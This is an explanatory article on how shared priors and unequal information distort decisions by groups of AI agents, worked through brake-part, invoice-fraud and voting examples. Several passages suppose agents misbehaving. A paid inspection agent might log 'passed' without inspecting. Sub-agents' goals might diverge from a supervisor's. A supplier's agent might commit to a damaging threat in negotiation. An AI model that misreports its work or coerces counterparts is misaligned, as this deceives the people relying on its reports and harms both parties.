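# How central priors and unequal information distort the collective outcomes of AI agents

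## What a central prior and unequal information are

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model (LLM), that takes in information about a task and acts on it, for example by answering a question, placing an order, writing code or handing work to another agent. Companies now put several agents on one task, and some agents trade or negotiate for their owners. The agents in such a group often start with the same belief because they all got it from one source, and they often hold different evidence. Statisticians and economists studied both conditions in people and firms long before LLMs existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

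Suppose a manufacturer has five AI agents assess a supplier of brake parts. It tells all five in their instructions that the supplier is reliable. Four have no other information. The fifth also has an inspection report showing that a recent batch failed. Each agent votes without seeing the others' information, and the group renews the contract by four votes to one.

The vote looks like a mistake. We need a little probability theory to work out whether it is one, and how much of it comes from the instruction rather than from the report that only one agent read.

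### Updating a prior

A *prior* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim before it sees its own evidence, and a *central prior* is one that all the agents get from a single source. The word "reliable" doesn't specify a probability, so we assume the agents take it to mean 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

The inspection report bears on the claim through its *likelihoods*: how probable a failed batch is if the supplier is reliable, and how probable it is if the supplier is not. Say that 2% of batches from reliable suppliers fail and 60% of batches from unreliable ones. What matters is the ratio of the two, here 1 to 30, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists under the names likelihood ratio and Bayes factor. The probability after the evidence is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them, and its odds form, in the wording of Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, is that the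 prior odds times the likelihood ratio yield the posterior odds:

9/1 × 1/30 = 3/10

Odds of 3 to 10 are a probability of 3/13, or about 23%. The fifth agent should now think the supplier is probably unreliable, while the other four should stay at 90%. The fifth agent's conclusion depends on how the agents interpret "reliable". If they had taken it to mean 99%, the same report would have lowered the fifth agent's probability only to 77%.

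A central prior can be sound. If the manufacturer took its 90% from its records of similar suppliers, the figure is a *base rate*, the frequency of a trait in the relevant population, which is a good starting point. But if the sentence was written before the factory changed owners, all five agents begin with the same error. The manufacturer may also have based the sentence on last year's inspection. In that case, an agent that finds that inspection in the archive should not count it again, because the prior already includes it.

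In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give each agent in their formal model an initial belief and a form of Bayes' rule for revising it, but they note that LLM agents only approximate this by reasoning over the text in front of them. In practice, researchers infer an agent's prior from its answers and choices. "Belief" is shorthand for what they infer, and doesn't imply that the agent stores a number for "supplier reliable".

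The inspection report is a *private signal*, evidence that only one or some of the agents can see. A *public signal* is evidence that every agent sees and knows the others see. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with one of its tasks, in which four agents must choose a safe haven after a chemical spill. All four receive the same scenario, shared facts and options. One agent's prompt also contains a clue about a drifting cloud, another's contains the decisive clue that a road has washed out, and a third's contains a clue about a radio. The fourth agent's prompt has a line in the same place telling the agent that it has no extra facts.

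A signal is public only if every agent has it and knows that the others have it too. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) also gives its agents shared and unshared facts, but the agents do not know which are which. The shared facts are therefore not strictly public, and an agent cannot tell which of its facts would be new to the group.

### How one belief reaches every agent

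The simplest way to give agents a central prior is to write the belief where all of them will read it. In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a user's request, assigns the parts to specialised workers and monitors their progress. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in groups of agents, describes this centralised design as one of the most widely used. An orchestrator that repeats a mistaken assumption in every assignment gives its workers a central prior, even if nobody intended it.

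One can test the effect of text in a prompt by removing it and running the agents again. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers add a description of how the agents relate to one another to each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task. They keep the task, the order of messages, the rule for who sees what and the model's settings the same. The paper uses "prior" more loosely, to mean an assumption about one's colleagues with no probability attached. One can still test the five agents the same way, by deleting the sentence about the supplier, running them again and comparing the votes.

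A shared memory, a store of notes that all the agents can read and write, can play the same role as an instruction. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents needed a value from a partner to complete their tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, under one version of the prompt, the partners succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 runs when they shared a store and in 0 of 50 when the store was private. A second implementation of the same experiment gave 47 and 0. With private stores, the agents still wrote notes in every run, but the notes didn't reach their partners. The result depends heavily on the model, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had at most one joint success in 50 even with the shared store. The agents were exchanging values they needed, so the experiment shows that useful information can pass through a shared store, but not how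 a false note would affect them.

Agents can also share a belief that nobody wrote down. Agents that run on the same base model, the large network that a developer trains before anyone adapts it to a particular job, inherit whatever beliefs it acquired in training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think it likely that a small number of similar models will power many agents, since only well-funded developers can build the most advanced ones. They warn that such agents would share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing, and that overlap in training data could make this worse. Such agents tend to make mistakes on the same cases, called *correlated errors*, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), for example, six identical agents debated investment recommendations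 and showed a geographical bias, which the researchers measured by how heavily the advice concentrated on the United States. Deleting a sentence can't remove a belief of this kind, and swapping in another model changes a great deal besides the prior.

Agents with different models and instructions may still consult the same service, such as a rating system or another LLM. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems in this role and call them centralised aggregators. An *aggregator* is any person, rule or AI system that combines many beliefs into one answer. The researchers accept that a centralised aggregator can in principle improve decisions, because it collects information from many scattered sources, but they worry about a feedback loop. People adopt the system's answers and repeat them in new text, developers train the next version on that text, and the system absorbs beliefs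 that it helped to create.

The answer from a service of this sort is also easy to mistake for evidence, because it arrives during the task rather than at the start. If the five agents in the brake-parts case had each asked the same rating service about the supplier, they would seem to have five confirmations but would have only one.

### What one agent knows and another does not

Hammond and colleagues define *information asymmetry* as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action. This definition covers cases that have very little in common and need different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

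Hidden quality means that one side knows more before a deal about the quality of what is being sold. The brake-parts supplier knows how often its parts fail, while the manufacturer has to guess. In the textbook example, the seller of a used car knows its condition better than the buyer does. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this can keep even good cars from selling.

Hidden action causes problems after a deal is made. Suppose the manufacturer pays an agent to inspect every batch. The manufacturer receives a row of "passed" entries and cannot tell, without repeating the work, whether the agent inspected anything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when a supervisor agent delegates subtasks to specialised agents, their relationship has the same structure as the one economists study between employers and employees. The specialised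 agents have private information that takes effort to observe, and their preferences can diverge from the supervisor's objective. This is a position paper that makes a case for using the economists' tools, and it does not establish how often AI sub-agents shirk.

In the original vote, by contrast, all five agents want a good supplier, so none gains by withholding evidence, but the evidence is *dispersed* among them. Hammond and colleagues attribute this to constraints on communication, since there may be too much to pass on or too little time before the decision. A better channel would, in principle, fix the problem. It would help much less with hidden quality, because a supplier can already send any message it likes and the manufacturer has no reason to take it at face value. Hammond and colleagues expect these strategic obstacles to become more important than communication constraints as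 AI systems get better at exchanging information.

Central priors and unequal information can occur together when a central agent holds an outdated belief and receives only some of the relevant information. This could be called "centralised prior bias", though that is not an established term in economics or AI research. Huang and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a central node "relies on outdated priors or selectively filtered reports" and so misallocates scarce resources or sets prices that disadvantage one side. This warning is part of their motivation, but their experiment is a negotiation between one supplier and one purchaser, with no central node.

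### What counts as distortion

*Distortion* is the gap between what a group does and what it would do under a stated benchmark. The size of that gap therefore depends on which benchmark is chosen.

For judgements the natural choice is the *pooled-information benchmark*: the decision that the group would make if it combined all its evidence correctly and counted each piece once. Suppose another of the five agents turns out to have delivery records that are twice as probable for a reliable supplier as for an unreliable one. If the inspection and the deliveries are independent of each other once one knows whether the supplier is reliable, their likelihood ratios simply multiply:

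9/1 × 1/30 × 2/1 = 6/10

The probability is 37.5%. If the manufacturer requires at least 80% to renew, the pooled evidence does not justify renewal, and the vote to renew is a distortion. This multiplication includes the prior once, although five agents hold it.

Hidden-profile experiments approximate the benchmark by giving all the facts to one agent. A *hidden profile* is a group task in which the evidence that all members share favours a wrong option and only the combined private evidence shows the right one. Groups with scattered facts got 30.1% of the answers right, and single agents with all the facts got 80.7%. The distortion is the difference, about 51 percentage points. It doesn't include all of the groups' errors, because the model gets nearly a fifth of the tasks wrong even when it has all the facts.

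However, pooling cannot detect a bad central prior, because the benchmark includes that prior. If the prior in the product above is 99% instead of 90%, the pooled odds come to 6.6 to 1, or 87%. The benchmark now favours renewal, the group renews, and the measured distortion is zero, even if the 99% had no basis. To detect a bad prior, one has to use outside information, such as the true base rate, or run the same system without the prior.

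That last comparison also applies to information asymmetries. Huang and colleagues use it to define exploitation. An agent exploits its information if it ends up better off, and the group worse off, than they would have been without the agent's advantage. An agent that uses its information to make everyone better off does not meet this definition.

The outcome of a trade is measured against the available gain. In one case used by Huang and colleagues, a supplier can produce a good for 40 and a purchaser would pay up to 120. Any deal between those prices creates a total gain of 80, and a failed negotiation loses all of it. They track the supplier's share of the gain, (p − c)/(m − c), where p is the price, c the cost and m the most that the purchaser would pay. At a price of 104 the supplier's share is 0.8, but the two sides together still gain 80, as they would at a price of 80. This inequality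 may be unfair, but it does not show that information caused a loss, or even that information caused the inequality, since a supplier that haggles better could also reach 104. Isolating the effect of information requires a comparison with a negotiation that is identical except for what each side knows.

Agents can disagree sharply even when each one reasons correctly. The fifth agent arrives at 23% and the other agents at 90%, yet all of them have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the evidence they have. The vote goes wrong because nobody combines that evidence.

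A bad outcome is also weak evidence. First, the decision behind it may have been right. Dropping a supplier with a 37.5% probability of being reliable is the right decision, but in three out of eight such cases the supplier will have been perfectly reliable. Second, when the outcomes of many runs lean one way, the lean may have arisen in the group rather than in the individual models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) builds on evidence that LLMs playing a simple coordination game can develop collective biases that the individual models do not have. Quadir, describing that study for City St George's, University of London, writes that populations of the same model on the same task can reach opposite outcomes only because one group is larger. Someone who saw only the final choices might well blame the model's prior, and would have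 to test the agents one at a time to find out whether it was responsible.

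## The case for giving agents a common prior

An agent needs a prior to use Bayes' rule. If nobody gives it one, it starts from what it learned in training or from a guess such as 50%. Designers can choose where the prior comes from. The first argument for a central source is that one party has often seen far more cases than any single agent will.

### What an accurate base rate is worth

Suppose a company uses AI agents to look for fraudulent invoices. One invoice in a hundred is fraudulent, and the agents have a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, for fraudulent and honest invoices alike. Out of 10,000 invoices, 100 are fraudulent and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. So only 90 of the 1,080 flagged invoices are fraudulent, about 8%. In odds:

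1/99 × 9/1 = 1/11

An agent that starts from 50% has prior odds of 1 to 1, and the same flag raises those odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

The difference affects which invoices the agents block. Say they block any invoice they think is more likely fraudulent than honest. Agents that start from 50% will block 990 honest invoices and let 10 fraudulent ones through. Agents that start from 1% won't block an invoice because of a single flag, so they will miss all 100 fraudulent ones. The company might still prefer to block every flagged invoice if a missed fraud costs it more than 11 times as much as a blocked honest invoice, but to work that out it needs to know that a flagged invoice has about an 8% chance of being fraudulent.

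Knowing this base rate changes the odds of fraud by a factor of 99, slightly more than two independent test results, which change them by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Even after two positive results on the same invoice, the probability of fraud is only 45%. An agent would also struggle to learn the base rate by itself, because after 50 invoices there is a 60% chance that it has seen no fraud at all. The company has records of 10,000 invoices, including about a hundred fraudulent ones.

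### Tracing disagreement to evidence

A common prior also makes disagreement informative. When the fifth agent in the brake-parts case reports 23%, and everyone knows that it started from 90%, the others can divide its posterior odds by its prior odds and recover the strength of its evidence:

3/10 ÷ 9/1 = 1/30

If they did not know its prior, they could not tell whether it had seen a damning report or had simply started out pessimistic.

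Much of economic theory relies on the *common-prior assumption*, which says that all agents' beliefs come from a single probability distribution that each agent updates on what it has observed. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in 1968. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) summarises the argument that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference in their probabilities should come from a difference in information. A central prior is one way to make the assumption true of AI agents, provided their training has not given them other beliefs that bear on the question.

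Assuming a common prior simplifies reasoning about other agents. Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, use this assumption to represent all the agents' beliefs in a single Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. In their example, a government that has not tested a vaccine can estimate how well it works from a rival's decisions, because the rival may have tested it.

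Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on very different information. *Common knowledge* requires each person to know both posteriors, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people meet this condition if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other.

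The proof starts with everything the two people commonly know. The first person might have observed any of several things consistent with this, and each must lead to the same posterior, or her posterior would not be common knowledge. Her probability given only the common knowledge is an average of those posteriors, so it equals her actual posterior. The same is true of the second person. Because they have the same prior, they must have the same probability given only the common knowledge, so their posteriors are equal.

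Two agents with a common prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, represented here as four production lines that might have made a brake part. Lines 1 and 4 make defective parts. Agent A can tell whether the part came from lines 1 or 2 or from lines 3 or 4, and agent B can tell only whether it came from line 4. The part came from line 1, so A's probability of a defect is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But B cannot rule out line 3, and if the part had come from there, A would not know B's figure.

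They will agree if they state their figures in turn. B learns nothing from A's 1/2, because A would give that figure whichever line the part came from. From B's 1/3, A learns that the part did not come from line 4. A then repeats 1/2. A would now be certain that the part was sound if it had come from line 3, so B rules out line 3 and moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two agents with a common prior and a finite number of possible observations always reach a common posterior by exchanging figures in this way. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then agree.

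The figure they agree on can still differ from the pooled-information benchmark. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Each will say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although showing each other the dice would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, as in the review's second example, a person's exact probability reveals the roll. But this works only if people state exact figures and their listeners can infer the roll from them. If the two people rounded to the nearest ten per cent, they would again learn nothing. AI agents that can share their evidence should therefore do so, even if they have a common prior.

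### When separately built agents have different priors

Agents built by different companies will often have different priors, all of them reasonable. Suppose two repair robots have to fix a fault at either a northern or a southern pumping station, and the job requires both of them. One thinks there is a 60% chance that the fault is in the north, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in the south. They cannot communicate, and each assumes that the other shares its view. They go to different stations and the repair fails, although both want the same thing. If they had shared either prior, they would at least have gone to the same station.

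Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems call this the *prior selection problem*. It can do more damage when one agent has private information about its own intentions. Suppose a supplier's agent demands an extra 30 from a manufacturer's agent and threatens to stop deliveries, which would cost the manufacturer 100 and hurt the supplier too. The threat may be a bluff, or the supplier's agent may have bound itself to carry it out. The manufacturer's agent puts the chance of a binding threat at 20%, so refusing has an expected cost of 20. That is less than the 30 demanded, and it refuses. But the supplier's agent assumed that both sides would use 40%, which would make the expected cost of refusing 40. It therefore expected the manufacturer's agent to pay, and bound itself to carry out the threat. Deliveries stop, which is the worst outcome for both companies.

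If both agents had used 40%, the manufacturer would have paid. If both had used 20%, the supplier's agent would not have bound itself, because it would have expected a refusal. A common prior prevents the breakdown in either case, even if it is inaccurate.

The companies could agree in advance on a rule that turns the data both of them can see into a probability. This would be more reliable than averaging the two agents' estimates, because the manufacturer's agent would have a reason to understate its own. The breakdown happened because the supplier's agent was wrong about the other agent's prior, and it would have held back if it had known that the manufacturer's agent was using 20%. A common prior is therefore not strictly necessary, but it is a simple way to prevent that mistake.

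### Keeping one belief in the orchestrator

Within a single company's system, the agents doing the work may not need to update a prior. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the orchestrator should hold one belief about the task and update it consistently with Bayes' rule, while the LLMs remain ordinary sources of text. Their reasons are that LLMs often fail to update as Bayes' rule requires, and that a model's confidence in its next word poorly predicts whether its answer will solve the task.

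In one of their examples, a computer system has failed and the orchestrator considers three possible causes: a memory leak, a clash between processes that run at the same time, or a change in an outside service. It gives each cause a probability. It can then ask one agent to read the logs and another to review recent code changes, and it treats their answers as noisy observations. It asks for another answer only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and it can pass the problem to a person if it remains too uncertain. The update rule is

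new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood^α

where α is a weight for the reliability of the agent that answered, which the orchestrator can learn from that agent's record. If α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller α weakens the evidence. In the brake-parts case, an α of 1/2 would turn the inspection report's ratio of 1/30 into about 1/5.5, and the probability that the supplier is reliable would fall from 90% to 62% instead of 23%.

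The prior can come from historical frequencies or from experts' default values. To measure what an agent's answer adds, the orchestrator estimates the probability of each outcome given that answer and divides it by the prior. This removes the prior from each agent's contribution, so the full calculation counts it only once, however many agents answer. Multiplying the agents' posteriors together would count it once per agent.

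Papamarkou and colleagues offer design patterns but did not test a working system. They concede that simple prompting methods do well on short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that an explicit Bayesian layer is needed to improve on them. They also warn that the orchestrator will become overconfident if it treats agents as independent when they share a model, data or prompts. An example in the review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* shows how much this can matter. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random. Both see heads. Each alone should be 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Together they should be 99% sure if they saw different flips, but only 90% sure if they saw the same one. If they don't know whether they saw the same flip,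 they should be about 94% sure.

### Morris's objections

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists rely so heavily on common priors when they readily accept that people can want different things. In the theory of choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, people can differ in both their starting probabilities and their utilities, which measure how much they value each outcome.

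One argument for a common prior is based on where priors come from. Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, announced a proof that if two Bayesians believe the process that produced their priors was equally likely to have swapped them, their priors must be the same. An agent that keeps a different prior must therefore believe that this process treated the two of them differently. With AI agents, there may be a record of how their priors were set. If a company tossed a coin to decide which of two agents to tell that a supplier is reliable, and both agents know this, neither has a reason to prefer its own instruction. If one instruction came from an inspector and the other from the supplier's brochure, the agents have a reason to treat them differently, but their disagreement is then about evidence rather than priors.

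Morris also argues that people who seem rational disagree in public all the time, and that an assumption which rules this out will fail to explain important features of the world. Aumann had anticipated this objection. He accepted that such disagreements might count against common priors but did not think them conclusive, because people who respect each other can still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Halpern and Kets (2012) offer another explanation in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, showing that agents with a common prior can agree to disagree if they interpret the same statement differently. This is an obvious risk for LLM agents. If one agent takes "reliable" to mean 90% and another takes it to mean 99%, they will form different priors from the same sentence.

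Morris's second objection is weaker against a designer than against an economist. An economist who assumes a common prior is making a claim about people that may be false, whereas a designer can try to give agents the same prior. The question about personal probabilities is harder to set aside, because someone has to choose the prior, and a company may have no reason to accept one chosen by the other side in a negotiation.

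Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, found that two Bayesians with different priors may never agree, even with an endless supply of shared signals, if they are uncertain how to interpret them. Economists have often assumed that enough shared evidence would bring such agents to agreement. For two agents to draw the same conclusion from failed batches, they need similar views on how often a reliable supplier's batches fail, so a common prior about the supplier alone may not be enough.

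### What the prior must be like

Agreement is no sign that a prior is accurate, since Aumann's theorem holds for any common prior. Suppose that fraud rises to 20% of invoices while the agents' instructions still give 1%. A flag now means that an invoice is probably fraudulent:

1/4 × 9/1 = 9/4, or 69%

The agents will all say 8% and let the invoice through. Whoever supplies the prior has to keep checking it against what happens. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the orchestrator's probabilities still match outcomes and, when they don't, giving new evidence less weight or passing decisions to a person. Giving new evidence less weight would make matters worse here, because the prior is out of date.

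The agents must also be able to give up the prior. No evidence can move an agent from a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. An agent that treats "the supplier is reliable" as certain will remain certain after any number of failed batches. If it instead assigns the claim a probability of 99.9%, three independent failures will lower that probability to about 4%.

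## The case against: how a central prior outweighs what agents know

Even a central prior well short of certainty can override the agents' evidence. Suppose a manufacturer has 11 AI agents judge whether a shipment of brake parts is sound. Each agent tests a different sample, and each test is right 70% of the time, whether the shipment is sound or defective. The tests err independently. Half of all shipments are sound. The manufacturer follows the agents' majority vote.

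### Votes that carry no evidence

If the agents start from 50%, each one votes as its test suggests. The majority is right when at least six of the 11 tests are right, which happens about 92% of the time. A larger group would be right more often. *Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) traces this result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if each juror is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

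Now suppose the manufacturer tells all 11 agents that 80% of shipments are sound. An agent whose test finds a fault calculates:

4/1 × 3/7 = 12/7, or 63%

An agent whose test finds a fault still votes "sound". An agent whose test finds no fault becomes 90% confident and votes the same way. The vote is therefore unanimous whatever the tests find, and the group is right half the time. Adding agents doesn't help, because a thousand of them would also follow the prior and vote "sound".

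A contrary signal loses to the prior whenever the prior is higher than the signal's accuracy. If the prior is p and the accuracy is q, the contrary signal leaves odds of

p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

and these are above 1 exactly when p is greater than q. The change at this threshold is abrupt. If the manufacturer says 69%, an agent with a contrary test falls to 49% and votes "defective", so the group is still right 92% of the time. If the manufacturer says 71%, the group's accuracy drops to 50%. The two statements are almost equally wrong.

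Most of the lost accuracy comes from the voting. Someone who pooled all 11 tests and started from the same mistaken 80% would reject a shipment when at least seven tests found a fault, and would be right 88% of the time. The mistaken prior therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and voting lowers it by another 38. Even if the prior were accurate and 80% of shipments were sound, the unanimous agents would be right 80% of the time, and pooling their tests would raise that to 94%.

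The manufacturer could fix this by asking each agent to vote based on its test alone, then applying the prior when counting the votes. It could also ask for probabilities, since an answer of 63% or 90% shows which result the agent got.

A second round of voting would not help, because the first round reveals nothing. Mossel and Tamuz give a more extreme case, in which agents with a prior of 90% and signals that are right 51% of the time reach consensus immediately and learn nothing from one another. But Mossel and Tamuz also prove that repeated voting works if private signals are sometimes strong enough to overturn the prior. Agents who see all the votes and update correctly then always reach consensus, and the probability that they are wrong shrinks exponentially as the group grows. One agent with decisive evidence has little effect on a single majority vote, but if it keeps voting the same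 way in later rounds, the others can infer how strong its evidence is. In the original brake-parts case, the agent with the inspection report could have persuaded the other four this way, if they knew it would hold out only for a good reason.

### Counting the prior eleven times

Reporting probabilities preserves the evidence, but the aggregator still has to combine them properly. Suppose seven of the 11 tests find a fault and four don't. The aggregator receives seven reports of 63% and four of 90%. Four of the faults cancel against the four clean results, which leaves three, so the correct calculation is:

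4/1 × (3/7)³ = 108/343, or 24%

The shipment is probably defective, although every agent thinks it is probably sound.

An aggregator that treats the 11 reports as independent evidence will multiply their odds together:

(12/7)⁷ × (28/3)⁴ ≈ 330,000

Odds of 330,000 to 1 make it practically certain that the shipment is sound. Both calculations use the same tests, but each agent's odds already include the prior odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the agents' odds together therefore counts the prior 11 times, which contributes a factor of 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million.

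To correct this, the aggregator divides the product by the prior odds once for every agent except one:

330,000 ÷ 4¹⁰ ≈ 0.31, or 24%

In general, when n agents have independent evidence, the pooled odds are the product of their posterior odds divided by the prior odds to the power n − 1. If the prior is 50%, the prior odds are 1 and dividing by them changes nothing, so the mistake can go unnoticed in tests with balanced questions.

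Averaging the 11 reports also fails. Their average is 73%, and no average could reach the correct 24%, because the lowest report is 63%. The cause is easier to see with log odds, the logarithms of the agents' odds. Averaging those gives 76%, because the average includes the prior once, at full strength, but each test at only one eleventh of its strength.

The correction also depends on knowing which prior the agents used. Suppose the manufacturer wrote "usually sound", which the aggregator took to mean 80% and the agents took to mean 90%. The pooled probability that the shipment is sound should then be 41%, but the aggregator would divide by 4¹⁰ instead of 9¹⁰ and get odds of about 2,400 to 1 that it is sound. It is better to ask the agents for their test results or likelihood ratios, because neither includes the prior.

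### How many opinions a group has

The errors in the tests so far have been independent. Agents that share a model or consult the same service are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and counting the prior correctly does not fix them.

Suppose that n agents each estimate a quantity, such as the failure rate of a part, and the manufacturer averages their estimates. Each agent's error has a variance of 1. A share c of that variance comes from a source common to all of them, and the rest is the agent's own. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then c. Averaging reduces the agents' own errors but leaves the common error untouched, so the variance of the average is:

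c + (1 − c)/n = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98. With a correlation of c, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/c, which is 2 here. If the correlation were 0.1, ten agents would be equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, so developers will often gain more by making agents less alike than by adding more of them.

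The formula applies to averages. For votes, how agents share their errors also matters. Two groups of 11 agents can have different majority accuracy even if every agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.5 in both groups. In the first group, all the agents copy a single shared answer in half of the cases and judge independently in the other half. Their majority is right 81% of the time. In the second group, each agent decides separately whether to copy the shared answer, and does so 71% of the time. Enough agents nearly always copy it to decide the vote, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

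In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call correlated weaknesses among similar models "monoculture collapse". They list it separately from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Agents that never communicate can still make correlated errors.

### Monoculture among competitors

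Shared errors can also cause harm when the agents work for different firms and each firm chooses its adviser freely. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

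Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm can have a level of accuracy at which each firm does better using it, whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

The reason is that separate rankings can leave a better candidate for the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice, but if they use separate rankings, they sometimes disagree about who is best, and the second firm then gets its own first choice. A first choice is usually better than a second choice, even when another ranking disagrees with it. The same reasoning suggests that a committee filling two posts may do better to meet again and draw up a new ranking for the second post than to appoint its original runner-up.

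An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than the evaluators cannot make up for the lost advantage of independence. Each firm that adopts the algorithm also ignores the effect on its competitor. When the firm that chooses first is more accurate, it is more likely to take the best candidate and leave worse ones for the other firm.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, qualities drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero and normally distributed errors, the total expected quality of the hires is about 4% lower with the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an expected quality of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. They also find that a shared ranking does no harm under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors. Under another standard model, with 15 candidates,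 the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own. A sufficiently accurate algorithm is better for everyone, since it nearly always picks the best candidates in the right order.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when candidates' values are never negative, firms that choose their advisers freely always achieve at least half of the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms and advisers. Their proof compares an equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its adviser, with the best possible choice of advisers. Each candidate hired under the best choice may, in the equilibrium, be taken by another firm that hires earlier. If the candidates taken this way account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least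 half as well. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of the best total are still available when the firms that would hire them under the best choice take their turns. If each firm alone switched to its adviser under the best choice, the values they would get add up to at least that much. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium total must be at least as high.

This guarantee holds only if rankings are more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no limit if rankings can be arbitrarily biased. The guarantee therefore covers a shared adviser that makes random mistakes, but not a central prior that systematically ranks bad options above good ones.

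### When agents gain by matching one another

The first three mechanisms don't require agents to care what the others do, but in many systems they have a reason to care. A designer may reward agents for agreeing with one another, or an agent may set a price that works only if it is close to its competitors' prices. A shared belief then also helps each agent predict what the others will do.

Morris and Shin built the standard model of this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each agent chooses a number and wants it to be close both to an unknown true value and to the other agents' numbers. It puts weight r on matching the others and 1 − r on matching the truth. All the agents see one public signal, and each also sees its own private signal. The *precision* of a signal, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, is α for the public signal and β for each private one. A central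 prior has the same effect on these agents as a public signal if it is normally distributed around the stated value and everyone knows that everyone has it.

An agent interested only in the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, the agents give it more:

α/(α + (1 − r)β)

They do this because each agent knows that the others have all seen the public signal but not its private one. An agent whose private signal is higher than the public one expects the others' estimates to be lower than its own, and expects them to think that everyone else's are lower still. Each further step in this reasoning brings the expected estimate closer to the public signal.

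In the model, matching is a zero-sum contest, in which one agent's gain is another's loss. The group's loss is therefore just the average squared distance between the agents' numbers and the truth, and its expected value is:

(α + (1 − r)²β)/(α + (1 − r)β)²

When r = 0.75 and β = 16, the expected loss without a public signal is 1/16, or 0.0625. Adding a public signal with a precision of 1 raises the loss to 2/25, or 0.08. The agents' numbers become less accurate, even though they have more information, because they give the signal a weight of 20% when the most accurate weight is 6%. With a weight of 6%, their loss would have fallen to 0.059.

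| Public precision (private = 16) | Weight the signal deserves | Weight agents give it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 0.0800 |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 0.0833 |
| 8 | 33% | 67% | 0.0625 |
| 16 | 50% | 80% | 0.0425 |

A small increase in public precision is harmful when α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. This can happen only if r is greater than 0.5, which means the agents care more about matching one another than about the truth. In the example, the loss peaks when α reaches this limit, which is 2.

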